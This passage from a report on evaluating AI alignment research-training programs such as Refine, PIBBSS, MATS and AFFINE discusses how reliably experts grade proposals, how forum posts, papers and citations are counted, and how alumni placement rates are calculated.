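Overall, the experts agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not change that. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion, and these made up fewer than one in five comparisons. Agreement rose to 83 percent when the scores also differed by at least two points, but fewer than 20 of about 350 comparisons met both conditions.

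The researchers built their benchmark from such clear cases, including pairs of proposals written for different questions. It has 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with its labels 77 percent of the time. This estimate applies to cases where one expert is sure and sees a large difference, so it does not measure how often experts agree in general.

Transcripts of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 percent both had found it confusing, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading could resolve most of these disagreements. But more time would probably not resolve the 23 percent of cases in which the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21 percent in which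 they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

AI models did worse than the human judges. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, and the others scored close to chance. Some models' preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its question, although judges were instructed not to focus on that. Because the test has so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, which made it difficult to compare the models.

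The comparison with people in *TASTE* was not quite fair because, as a reader pointed out in the paper's online discussion, the human judges had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be more accurate to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion. Still, a program could not safely hand the grading to a model to save its experts' time.

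Models do much better when results can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models in this test learn from each experiment whether their last idea was good, which a judge of proposals cannot do. *rTaste* (2026), a study of experiments that AI agents propose, cites earlier findings that judgments of research ideas can change once someone carries them out.

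### Grading theory at the end of a program

Theoretical work is harder to grade than these empirical proposals. A panel can settle whether a proof is correct, but the value of most theoretical work depends on whether its definitions capture something important, and theorists disagree about that. Differences in expectations and values caused 44 percent of the disagreements about the empirical proposals, and would probably cause a larger share of disagreements about theoretical work.

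On the other hand, participants in a real program may differ more from each other than the proposals did. One model wrote all 135, and the researchers had it discard the weaker drafts, so the judges were often comparing proposals of similar quality. A panel might easily agree that one participant's essay is confused and another's is excellent, but still be unable to rank the rest. If only about 5 percent of a panel's comparisons were clear, as in the study, a cohort of 12 people would yield three or four clear comparisons among its 66 possible pairs, too few to rank the participants or to show that one cohort did slightly better than the last.

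The study suggests how to run such a panel. Each piece of work should have at least four judges who neither taught nor mentored its author. They should score it alone, record their confidence, discuss it in pairs and revise their scores. An organiser can compare the pairs' scores and publish the rate of agreement alongside the grades. If the pairs agree no more often than they would by chance, readers should ignore the grades. Authors should also be able to answer questions before the final scores, since misreading is common and easy to correct.

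A panel like this takes a lot of expert time. The ten researchers spent about 90 hours in total on 135 short proposals. If four judges each spent two hours reading and one hour discussing each participant's work, a program with 20 participants would need 240 hours of judging, or six weeks of full-time work for one senior researcher. These researchers are also in demand as mentors, and many programs would rather have them teach. Refine's five outside judges each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants. This takes less time, but it may leave too few judges per participant to measure how much the judges agree.

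The panel's comments may help participants more than its grades, since a judge who explains why an approach fails can save someone months of work. The grades become useful later if the organisers keep them. A program can record each judge's ratings and reasons in the final week, then ask different judges to rate the same people three years later without showing them the earlier scores. Nobody would have to guess what they had once thought of a participant, and after several cohorts the organisers would know whether their panel could identify good theorists.

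## Research output: forum posts and papers

Evaluators count participants' research output more often than they grade it, because grading takes weeks of senior researchers' time. Participants in theory programs mostly publish forum posts and papers. They can write a forum post in a day and publish it without anyone's approval. A paper takes months and may go through peer review, in which other researchers check the work before a journal or conference accepts it. Counting posts favors different people and different kinds of research than counting papers does, and a program that tries to raise either count may change what its participants work on.

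### How posts and papers earn their scores

Alignment posts appear mainly on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018. Its founders wanted a place where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A post's karma is the sum of readers' up and down votes, with established users' votes counting for more. An evaluator can collect karma scores for free within days.

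Refine is an example of how little forum scores may indicate about research. Its cohort wrote roughly 25 posts. Eight of them, by three participants, are on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page and have between 12 and 23 points. The highest-scoring is a review of a machine learning safety course. Five of the eight have no comments, though readers may have commented on the copies on LessWrong. Adam Shimi's announcement of the program has 45 points and his retrospective 51, so forum members were more interested in the program than in anything these participants wrote during it.

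A paper usually starts as a preprint, which its authors put online before review. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free archive whose moderators check submissions for topic and form but not the argument. Referees read the paper later, if the authors submit it to a journal or conference. In mathematics, publication follows the preprint by about 18 months on average, and by more than two years in number theory and algebra, according to Hulek and Teschke's *zbMATH Open as a tool for bibliographical studies*, which matched published articles to their preprints. The paper is then scored by how often other researchers cite it.

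| | Forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appear | The same day | Days for a preprint; in mathematics, about 18 months more for a journal |
| Who checks it | Whoever comments, possibly nobody | Referees, at the journal or conference stage |
| Usual score | Karma, comments, links from other posts | Acceptance, citations |
| Main readers | People already in the alignment community | Academics and anyone who searches scholarly databases |
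| What the score misses | Readers who use an idea without voting | Unfinished concepts, failed attempts, advice to a mentor |

Peer review gives less assurance than the table may suggest. In a pilot study reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), researchers coded alignment papers for five signs of rigorous practice and found no independent verification in any of them. The planned full study covers four empirical areas and no theory. Proofs are easier to verify than experiments because a referee can work through them without rerunning anything.

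### Arguments for each form

Forum posts suit concepts that are still changing. A theorist who posts a definition can learn within a day that it has a counterexample, before building a proof on it. After their first fellowship, the PIBBSS organisers, including Nora Ammann, argued that fellows who held back their ideas for a paper delayed the discussion and criticism that would have improved those ideas. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also wanted to keep rough thoughts on the forums. He suggested that work that took under 300 hours should probably not go on arXiv, since moderators there apply a higher standard.

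The main argument for papers is that more people can find them. In 2022 the researcher Jan Brauner urged alignment researchers to also put their best forum posts on arXiv, so that Google Scholar would list them and other researchers would cite them. Each citation draws more readers, some of whom may be outside the alignment community and notice different flaws. A former research consultant agreed, saying that when they prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies, they had almost always left out work that scholarly databases did not index.

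Some reviews of the field leave out forum posts and preprints. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers peer-reviewed research up to 1 November 2023 and excludes preprints, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it lists as a limitation. Such a review would miss all of Refine's posts and any preprint from the first PIBBSS fellowship. Even academics who read a post may not cite it. In *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a short post from January 2023, the writer complained that neither site offered an easy way to cite its posts in a paper, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, did. Academics can get used to citing informal work, though. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) found that scholarly publications were citing the London School of Economics' blog posts more and more often. The most cited blog was about research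 impact, perhaps because people who write on that subject are readier to cite unusual sources. Citations to a post therefore depend on its readers' habits as well as its quality.

Turning a post into a paper takes a lot of time. According to David Manheim, who worked with Issa Rice on a paper about why people do agent foundations research, Rice spent under 20 hours writing the original post and 89 hours converting it, and Manheim spent another 20 to 60 on the conversion. The conversion therefore took 109 to 149 hours, or 23 to 31 percent of a 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week. Manheim thought the additional text, figures and references improved the work, but that the scholarly tone and the struggle with page margins did not.

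arXiv may also reject the paper. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, twice submitted a well-regarded post about how a small network learns arithmetic, and arXiv rejected it both times, even though the second version was in standard academic format. It also rejected, without explanation, a book-length series of posts by Steve Byrnes, one of Refine's outside judges. By contrast, a mathematician with 28 papers on the site said that submitting one took under 15 minutes and had never caused a problem. A paper count therefore partly measures whether a trainee already knows academic conventions, so it may favor a doctoral student in physics over a self-taught theorist.

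### The PIBBSS fellows' output, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the PIBBSS organisers saw interesting progress from at least 6 to 10 of their 20 fellows, including work on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system (one whose state changes over time by fixed rules), and on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI. But they wrote that too little of this progress had become output that could be communicated to others before the fellowship ended, and they called this perhaps the most important thing to improve.

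The organisers suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame. Many fellows had university careers, where papers count but forum posts do not, so they tended to aim for something like a paper and had little to show by September. The organisers planned to push fellows towards quicker, intermediate output and to be more careful about admitting people with competing obligations.

When a reader asked why the retrospective did not link to any research, the organisers replied that some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, some wanted to develop their work further, and some were considering whether publication could do harm. Other projects were mainly meant to inform a mentor's research and might never produce a public document. One of two teams working on goal-directed behavior had posted updates on the Alignment Forum. A count of posts or papers in early 2023 would have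 missed most of the progress the organisers believed they had seen, as well as an introduction to AI risk that three fellows were writing for physicists and biologists. The organisers offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with anyone assessing the projects.

The organisers also compared types of project. Nine of the 18 projects concerned agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of these gained research momentum. Results varied more among five projects that applied ideas from other sciences to the foundations of present-day machine learning, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The successful ones were mostly by fellows who already knew machine learning. The theoretical projects benefited from a shared vocabulary, because decision theorists and complexity scientists already ask similar questions about agents.

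PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows were more senior than the 2023 fellows, that their work was closer to publication, and that their projects dealt more with existing AI systems. Aron Vallinder studied how cooperation evolves among language models, and AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents, accepted the work as an extended abstract. Matthew Clarke measured how features inside language models occur together and was preparing the results for publication. At least three of the 12 fellows in 2024 ran tests or measurements on language models, and others worked on the mathematics of training them. In 2022, only two of 20 fellows had done experimental or applied work on machine learning.

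The organisers' view of papers had changed too. In 2022 they listed the pull towards papers as a shortcoming, but in 2024 they presented publication-ready work as a gain. Measuring output may have pushed the fellowship away from theory. But PIBBSS had also recruited more experienced academics, who know how to finish a paper, and had deliberately begun to favour more concrete research directions. The whole field was also paying more attention to language models. All of these would have moved the fellowship in the same direction, and their effects cannot be separated using the published reports.

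Still, the organisers evidently thought the shift had gone far enough, since they planned a better balance between technical and theoretical work for 2025. They could investigate the cause by comparing each fellow's first-week proposal with the final project. If fellows arrive with theoretical questions and leave with experiments, something in the program is causing the shift, but if they already propose experiments in the first week, the cause is recruitment.

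The 2024 cohort also produced fewer finished pieces of writing than "publication-ready" suggests. In its public report, PIBBSS linked to recorded talks by 11 of the 12 fellows, but to only one full paper, two LessWrong posts and one published work in progress. Other papers were forthcoming, and an evaluator counting again in 2026 would probably find more.

### Where three theory outputs went

*Factored space models*, the full paper by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, came from Magdalena Wache's fellowship project. It addresses a weakness of causal graphs, the standard diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. These graphs fail when some variables completely determine another, as the pixels in a photograph determine the position of an object in it. This matters for alignment because an AI system may reason about the world at several levels of detail at once.

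The paper's central idea is structural independence. If someone tosses two coins, A and B, knowing the result of A doesn't help predict B, whatever the bias of each coin, so the two results are structurally independent. Whether the coins match is also independent of A if B is fair, because the chance of a match is then one half either way. But if B lands heads 60 percent of the time, the chance of a match is 60 percent when A is heads and 40 percent when A is tails. This independence depends on B being fair, so it is not structural. The paper proves that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they stay statistically independent for every such choice of probabilities.

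*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024), by one of the co-authors, develops the same idea for more general probability spaces. Mayer gives each variable a "history", roughly the set of independent sources it depends on. Coin A's history contains only A, while the history of whether the coins match contains A and B. Two variables are structurally independent when their histories do not overlap. This paper is the clearest follow-up to the fellowship's result, but it is evidence that the idea's inventors can develop it further, not that outsiders find it useful.

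The idea also began long before the fellowship. Scott Garrabrant published an earlier version, called finite factored sets, as forum posts in 2021 and put a nearly identical paper on arXiv that September. Wache published an illustrated explanation of it in December 2022, and so was already an expert on the subject when the fellowship began in June 2024. That explanation has 189 karma points on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, about eight times the 23 points for one of Garrabrant's own technical instalments. Readers evidently give more karma to accessible writing, which is valuable but is not the same as new theory. PIBBSS credited the project with reaching a polished state in a short time, which suggests that the fellowship got Wache to the same place sooner.

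How much the paper adds to PIBBSS's publication count depends on the counting rules. A university database lists it as a preprint, so it would add one to a count of preprints and nothing to a count of peer-reviewed papers. An evaluator who splits credit equally among the six authors would credit PIBBSS with one sixth of a paper.

The influence of Refine's posts is harder to trace. Paul Bricman's "Representational Tethers", about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and Bricman's post on testing alignment proposals against risk scenarios each have 17 points and no comments on the Alignment Forum. Those scores are consistent with a dead end, but also with an idea that a single reader found useful and built on privately. An evaluator could also check the later posts and comments that link to each post, which LessWrong lists below it. The evaluator would need to read these links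 as well as count them, because of the eleven links to Brauner's appeal for papers, two come from weekly digests of new posts and four from comments.

An older theory post by Garrabrant classified the ways in which a measure stops tracking what it is supposed to measure once people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). Manheim pushed for a paper on the subject and, with Garrabrant and others, put in about another hundred hours to produce it. By Manheim's count, the paper gathered 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022, so an evaluation after one year would have counted only 12 percent of the 2022 total. Two papers that Manheim had posted more recently had no recorded citations yet.

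### How long recognition takes

Mathematicians have better citation data than alignment researchers do. Hulek and Teschke used zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical literature with almost 50 million references, and found that the works mathematicians cite are almost 18 years old on average. This average has been rising since the late 1960s. Raw citation counts are misleading because a paper can gain citations simply from growth in the literature, so Hulek and Teschke divided the citations to papers from a given year by all the references mathematicians made in the citing year.

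By this measure, citations usually peak three years after publication, or about five years after the preprint, and more than half come more than eight years after publication. If the December 2024 preprint by Garrabrant and colleagues follows this pattern, its citations will peak around the end of 2029, and more than half will come after mid-2034. Hulek and Teschke concluded that a citation measure needs to cover at least five years, and that useful figures come too late for career decisions.

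Bannister and Teschke (2017), in *An Update on Time Lag in Mathematical References*, found that in most areas a mathematical paper takes between seven and ten years to receive half its citations, again adjusting for the growth of the literature. Posting early does not appear to shorten this, since citations to preprints followed much the same long-term pattern as citations to published papers. For journals generally, Davis and Cochran put the half-life at 6.5 years, based on 13,455 journals, as Price (2015) reported in *New Research Article*. The comparison is rough because Davis and Cochran defined half-life slightly differently, as the median age of cited articles.

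Alignment theory may move faster than mathematics. It has fewer researchers, who read each other's posts within days, and some of its questions will become less important as AI systems change. Its citations may therefore come earlier and fade sooner than those in mathematics, as they do in mathematical physics. A program that uses citations should still plan to wait about five years.

Glänzel warned in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* that few cases resemble Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which had little influence until decades after he published it. Organisers should therefore be cautious about using Mendel's example to explain a lack of citations. Glänzel's finding is consistent with the slow pattern in mathematics, since a paper can collect most of its citations late and still have some early on. An evaluator can therefore infer very little from a small number of citations after three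 years, but should count it against the work if nobody outside the author's circle has cited it after five or six.

Citation counts are also hard to compare between participants from different fields. *Citation rates in mathematics* (2012) found that among mathematicians who had won the same prize or grant, those in some subfields had consistently fewer citations than those in others. If the prize committees were right that these people were of similar quality, citations partly reflect the size and citation habits of each subfield. PIBBSS participants come from fields ranging from neuroscience to philosophy, so ranking them by citations would be even less reliable.

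### One cohort under three counts

A hypothetical cohort of ten participants illustrates how much the choice of what to count matters. Five years after the program, an evaluator records each participant's forum posts, their papers, and the number of later works by unconnected researchers that use one of their results or definitions.

| Participant | Posts | Papers | Later works by others that use the person's work |
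|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| I | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 10 | 20 |

The top three by posts are A, B and C. By papers they are G, followed by D and I, and by reuse they are H, C and F. Only C appears in two of these lists. H ranks near the bottom on posts and ties for last on papers, but H's single post introduced a definition that other people needed.

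These differences affect whom the organisers recruit next. If they choose people who resemble the participants with the most papers, they will favour people like D, G and I, who may well be experienced academics, and reject people like H. If they reward posts, they will get more people who write often. Using either count would not help them find people like H, whom a hits-based program exists to find.

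Reuse comes closest to measuring research progress, but in a cohort this small one participant can change the average a lot. H accounts for 60 percent of the total. The average is two later works per participant, or about 0.9 without H, and the median is 0.5. Comparing this program with another on average reuse would mostly show which had admitted someone like H. The count also includes works that cite a definition only to reject it.

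A program can collect better evidence than any of these totals by asking each alumnus, two and five years after the program, which piece of their work others have used most and who used it. The organisers can then ask those users what they would have done without it. This would take a few days for ten people.

### When a model can write the proof

Counting papers made some sense when a correct proof showed that its author could find one. The median author in zbMATH Open has two publications, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had worked from about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

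About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs among mathematicians. A program confirms that each step, written in a formal language, follows from the previous ones. This removes most of the doubt about whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

A count of papers becomes less useful for evaluating trainees whenever a tool helps weak trainees more than strong ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of strong trainees and 10 percent of weak ones could once finish a correct theoretical paper in three months. Finishing a paper then multiplied the odds that a trainee was strong by six. If an AI model raises these shares to 95 and 80 percent, finishing a paper multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Failing to finish one becomes stronger evidence of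 weakness, because it divides the odds by four instead of a little over two.

AI can also do alignment research that doesn't involve proofs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to correct known failures in other AI models. On every failure that human researchers had also tried to fix, the agents beat the best human idea within hours. In another test, an agent spent about 60 hours on an early version of a more capable model, tried over 50 solutions and reached alignment scores close to those of the finished version. Each failure had a score that the agents could try to improve, and theoretical alignment research usually has no such score.

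AFFINE's organisers draw on this difference when they argue that finding the right question is the scarce skill. Developers can easily check and reward good answers within an existing framework, so the organisers expect AI to keep improving fastest there. Abram Demski, a theorist who mentored at the seminar, reported that with Claude Opus 4.8 he could keep making progress in a way he previously could not. The organisers expect people to hand the alignment of superintelligence over to such systems, and they see two problems with this even if the systems are trustworthy. It is very hard to judge intellectual work that you could not do yourself, and the systems will be weakest where nobody has yet stated the problem properly, so progress would depend on the people who can state it.

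The argument is weakest in assuming that people will keep this advantage. AI models were poor judges in the study by Baig and colleagues, which seems to support AFFINE. But the human experts in that study hardly agreed with each other, so it is not clear that people are reliably good judges either, or that a month-long program can teach the skill. AFFINE's organisers have offered no test of whether participants ask better questions than before.

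The same AI systems could make such a test easier. When a trainee turns a vague worry into a precise question, a model may now be able to answer it within days, and the trainee can then find out whether the answer helps anyone. A program could list its participants' questions and note which ones a model answered and which ones other researchers took up. It could also ask each participant to explain in person why a definition has the form it does and what goes wrong without each of its conditions, which would be difficult for a trainee who relied on a model to write the paper.

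## Tracking alumni careers

Besides what alumni have written, organisers and funders want to know whether they stayed in the field. To find out, an evaluator checks what each person was doing some time after the program and reports the placement rate, which is the share who were working on alignment. Jobs are easier to count than research ideas, and most alumni will have found a job within a year or two. But organisers rarely hear from all alumni, and the rate depends heavily on which jobs they count. Both problems are worse for theory programs, because their alumni often work alone or move into neighbouring kinds of research.

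### How to arrive at a placement rate

The evaluator needs a complete list of participants, including people who left early, and a rule for counting anyone who took part more than once. About 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, according to a comment on *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go*, Chris Clay's analysis of fellows' public profiles. Adding up the cohorts would therefore count some people more than once.

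A correction by MATS shows how much the rules about which respondents to count matter. MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey, or five people, worked on AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). Two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. That left one person out of 72, or 1.4 percent. Including the two late respondents would have raised the figure to 4.1 percent, but MATS had left out other late answers and thought that adding only these two would mislead. The late answers may still be informative, because people who take months to reply could resemble those who never do.

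Before looking anyone up, the evaluator also has to define "working in the field". MATS let alumni classify themselves. Of the 72 respondents, 49 percent said they were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29 percent said they were doing independent alignment research. MATS combined these for its main result of 78 percent. Alumni can interpret the categories differently, however. One respondent was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, and some people on safety teams at large AI companies ticked both alignment and capabilities.

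Alumni in the 2024 survey had also had different amounts of time to find work, from less than one year to about two, because the survey covered four programs from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It would be fairer to assess everyone the same number of months after their own program ended. MATS did something similar for a program extension in spring 2024, surveying and interviewing 18 people about five months afterwards.

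Surveying alumni too early can overstate job placement and understate research output. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, 33 of the 106 respondents it could assign to a later cohort were from the eighth, which ran that summer. MATS recorded 32 of the 33 as working at an AI safety organisation, but that count may include people who were still on the program. About 36 percent of the 33 had published something since taking part, compared with about 77 percent of the respondents from earlier cohorts.

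An evaluator can survey alumni, search their public profiles or look for their publications. Alumni can describe unpaid or unannounced work in a survey, if they answer it. A profile search also covers people who ignore surveys, but finds only what they chose to display. Publications help with independent researchers, who may have no employer to list. It makes sense to use all three and record the source of each answer.

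Someone then has to decide whether each person meets the definition. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, used personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and called the results directional. A second person could code the same profiles without seeing Clay's decisions, and how often the two agreed would show how much the results depend on individual judgment. This is feasible for a small program, since one coder spending half an hour per person could get through all 73 PIBBSS alumni in about 37 hours.

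### Published placement rates

Three published rates are close to 80 percent. MATS found its 78 percent in 2024. In the advertisement for its summer 2026 cohort, MATS wrote that it had supported 446 fellows, with about 80 percent of alumni working directly in AI safety or security and about 10 percent having co-founded AI safety startups. Clay examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, and estimated that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay found the match with MATS encouraging.

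The match is weaker support than it looks, because both methods probably miss the same people. Clay could find only fellows who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they made up between a third and a half of all alumni. A commenter compared Clay's 218 MATS profiles with MATS's own count of 446 and suspected that people who had left AI would be less likely to mention a program their new employers had never heard of. The commenter thought senior safety researchers might also remove it to get fewer unsolicited messages, but considered this less likely. People who have left the field also have less reason to fill in a MATS survey. Clay's profiles also included current participants, and counting them as working in the field would raise the rate further.

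The 2025 MATS survey gives an even higher rate, but its table and written conclusions don't match. The table puts 83 to 100 percent of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, or about 95 percent overall, while the conclusions give 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also puts about 81 percent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. If both columns are right, at least 76 percent of respondents worked at both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. Someone on a lab's safety team might count as both, but Clay found that most fellows in the field worked for nonprofits. Respondents may have been able to name several employers, or their answers may have been miscoded. MATS counted unanswered questions as "no", but that would make the rates too low, not too high.

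MATS warned that respondents to this survey were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and advised reading the results as an upper bound on its impact. The 123 respondents equal about 28 percent of the 446 fellows, though some of those fellows may have joined after the survey. When a reader of the 2024 report asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately tracing where each alumnus worked, usually from public information. In 2026 it was preparing a new analysis of its impact.

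There is much less public data on the careers of theory program alumni. PIBBSS says its alumni have gone to places including Anthropic, the AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google, and that some founded safety organisations. It does not say how many went to each, so the list could reflect a single alumnus at each place. The list also includes "academia", but PIBBSS recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, so some of these placements may be people returning to their previous positions.

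Clay's dataset has 31 PIBBSS fellows, fewer than half of the program's alumni. Clay published a single placement rate for all nine fellowships, and PIBBSS fellows make up less than 5 percent of the profiles. Even if all 31 had left the field, the combined rate would still be 80 percent if the other fellowships averaged 84 percent.

### When half the alumni do not answer

The largest gap in the 2024 MATS survey is the alumni who did not reply. The 72 respondents were 46 percent of alumni, so about 85 of about 157 alumni did not answer. Of the respondents, 56 were in the field. The share of all alumni in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 157), if no nonrespondents were, to 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them were.

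If a share *r* of alumni answer and a share *s* of those are in the field, the true rate is between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). These limits differ by 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer, whatever the respondents said. If 80 percent of the MATS respondents had been in the field, the limits would have been 37 and 91 percent, just as far apart. The table applies the formula to three definitions of success.

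| Definition | Respondents who met it | Possible range for all alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 23–77% |
| The same, or doing independent alignment research | 78% | 36–90% |
| Has published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% | 31–85% |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely, since some nonrespondents were surely in the field and some were not. An evaluator can narrow the range by stating an assumption about them. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall rate would be about 57 percent. If they were three-quarters as likely, it would be about 67 percent. The 78 percent that MATS reported is right for all alumni only if nonrespondents were as likely as respondents to be in the field, and MATS's own warning about its later survey suggests they were not.

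Clay's estimate has the same problem. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and 80 percent of those people are in the field, the true rate is between 40 and 90 percent. If they cover a third, it is between 27 and 93 percent.

Searching for the people who did not reply helps more than improving the questionnaire. If MATS could establish from public sources what 60 of the 85 alumni who did not reply were doing, the range would narrow from 54 percentage points to 16. Each missing person matters more in a small cohort, since one untraced participant widens the range by 5 points in a cohort of 20 and by 20 points in a cohort of five. But the organisers of a small program usually know everyone and can write to the last few people or ask their friends from the cohort.

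Evaluators sometimes leave alumni they cannot trace out of the calculation, or count them as failures. Leaving them out assumes they are like the alumni who responded. Counting them as failures presents the lowest possible rate as the best estimate. It is clearer to report the number of untraced alumni next to the rate.

### Where theorists go

A program that trains people in theory has to decide whether it aims to produce theorists or people who work on AI safety in any way. In a hypothetical cohort of 20, two years after the program, two alumni have paid posts in theoretical alignment research, and four do such research independently, on grants or savings. Five have moved to interpretability or other experimental safety research, and two to AI policy. Four have university posts in other subjects, and the evaluator cannot trace the remaining three.

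| What counts as a placement | Alumni | Rate | Rate if the three untraced alumni also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work on AI safety, paid or not | 13 | 65% | 80% |
| A paid job in AI safety | 9 | 45% | 60% |
| Theoretical alignment research, paid or not | 6 | 30% | 45% |
| A paid post in theoretical alignment research | 2 | 10% | 25% |

An organiser could truthfully report any of the rates in the third column. The widest definition suits PIBBSS, which is only partly a theory program. Refine aimed to produce conceptual researchers, so its organiser would have needed a definition that requires theory. AFFINE's organisers would now want to count policy work as well.

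Some moves out of theory are also good decisions. A participant may work on a definition for six months, conclude that it leads nowhere and take a job testing AI models. The program may have helped that person judge the definition correctly. Others learn that the field does not suit them. One MATS alumnus called the experience slightly negative because it left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, but added that this realization might be for the better. To tell these cases from failures, an evaluator has to ask people why they moved.

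Theory alumni who want to stay in theory may not find paid work, because few organisations have employed people to do it. A commenter on a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) agreed that the research needed an institutional home and complained that there was still no new one. This may be changing. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch of Sequent (now Resolution), a nonprofit founded by researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research organisation that applies mathematics to alignment. The founders plan to back several theoretical and empirical approaches at once and to automate much of the research. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they want more theory because it helps them decide which automated work to trust.

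If Resolution hires many theorists, theory programs' placement rates will probably rise even without any change in their training. An evaluator comparing the 2022 and 2026 cohorts of the same fellowship would need to account for this, for instance by recording how many theory jobs were open when each cohort finished.

Many theorists work independently and are easy to miss, because their profiles may still show their last employer or a doctorate in another subject. Among the 2024 MATS respondents, 21 were independent researchers. A search that missed all of them would have found a placement rate of 49 percent instead of 78 percent. The share of independent researchers could be larger among theorists, who need no laboratory or large computing budget.

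Independent research is also an unstable position. One MATS alumnus had been applying for AI safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they could make a difference. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A year after a program, the "independent" category will contain both committed theorists and people who are about to give up. Asking the same people again after three years would separate the two groups better than any question asked at one year.

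### What Refine's participants did next

Refine finished in 2022, so enough time has passed to check whether its result of zero out of five was premature. Adam Shimi did not say in the retrospective which participant reached which outcome, but Conjecture had already named all five: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. At least two have since announced new organisations or programs under their own names.

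Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the nonprofit's main research agenda was QACI and that several researchers intended to join full-time. QACI is a plan for what Leake calls formal alignment, in which researchers would write down a goal completely in mathematics and then build an AI that aims to maximise it. Leake later argued that such an AI would not need continual correction from people. It could instead take a single action, probably designing a second, very robust AI that would keep itself aligned.

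Leake's work with Orthogonal is the closest any of the five is known to have come to Refine's goal, because Leake had both an agenda and an organisation to pursue it. It is debatable whether the agenda was radically different, since Leake described Orthogonal's work as one kind of agent foundations, an established area, and largely shared MIRI's view of the risks. The announcement also shows only what Leake intended. Leake expected significant progress within months to years, and an evaluator would have to read the later research to see whether that happened.

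A count of early output would have missed Leake. The AI Alignment Forum's page for Refine lists posts by Chin, Bricman and Gietelink Oldenziel, but none by Leake. The number of posts someone has on such a page may depend as much on how the posts were tagged as on who wrote them.

Gietelink Oldenziel went into a different kind of work, handling strategy and outreach at Timaeus while studying for a doctorate at University College London. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organisation in October 2023, and its researchers later helped to found Resolution. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how structure forms inside neural networks as they learn. Gietelink Oldenziel also has a paper on how language models represent information internally, which the bibliography *Alexander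 Gietelink Oldenziel* lists among the proceedings of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

Much of Gietelink Oldenziel's work since then has been building the field of theoretical alignment. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited people to a conference on the subject. His other LessWrong posts announce two agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University, a planned alignment journal, and the Iliad Intensive and Fellowship. A participant in Refine, a small program for theorists, is therefore helping to promote another that teaches far more people.

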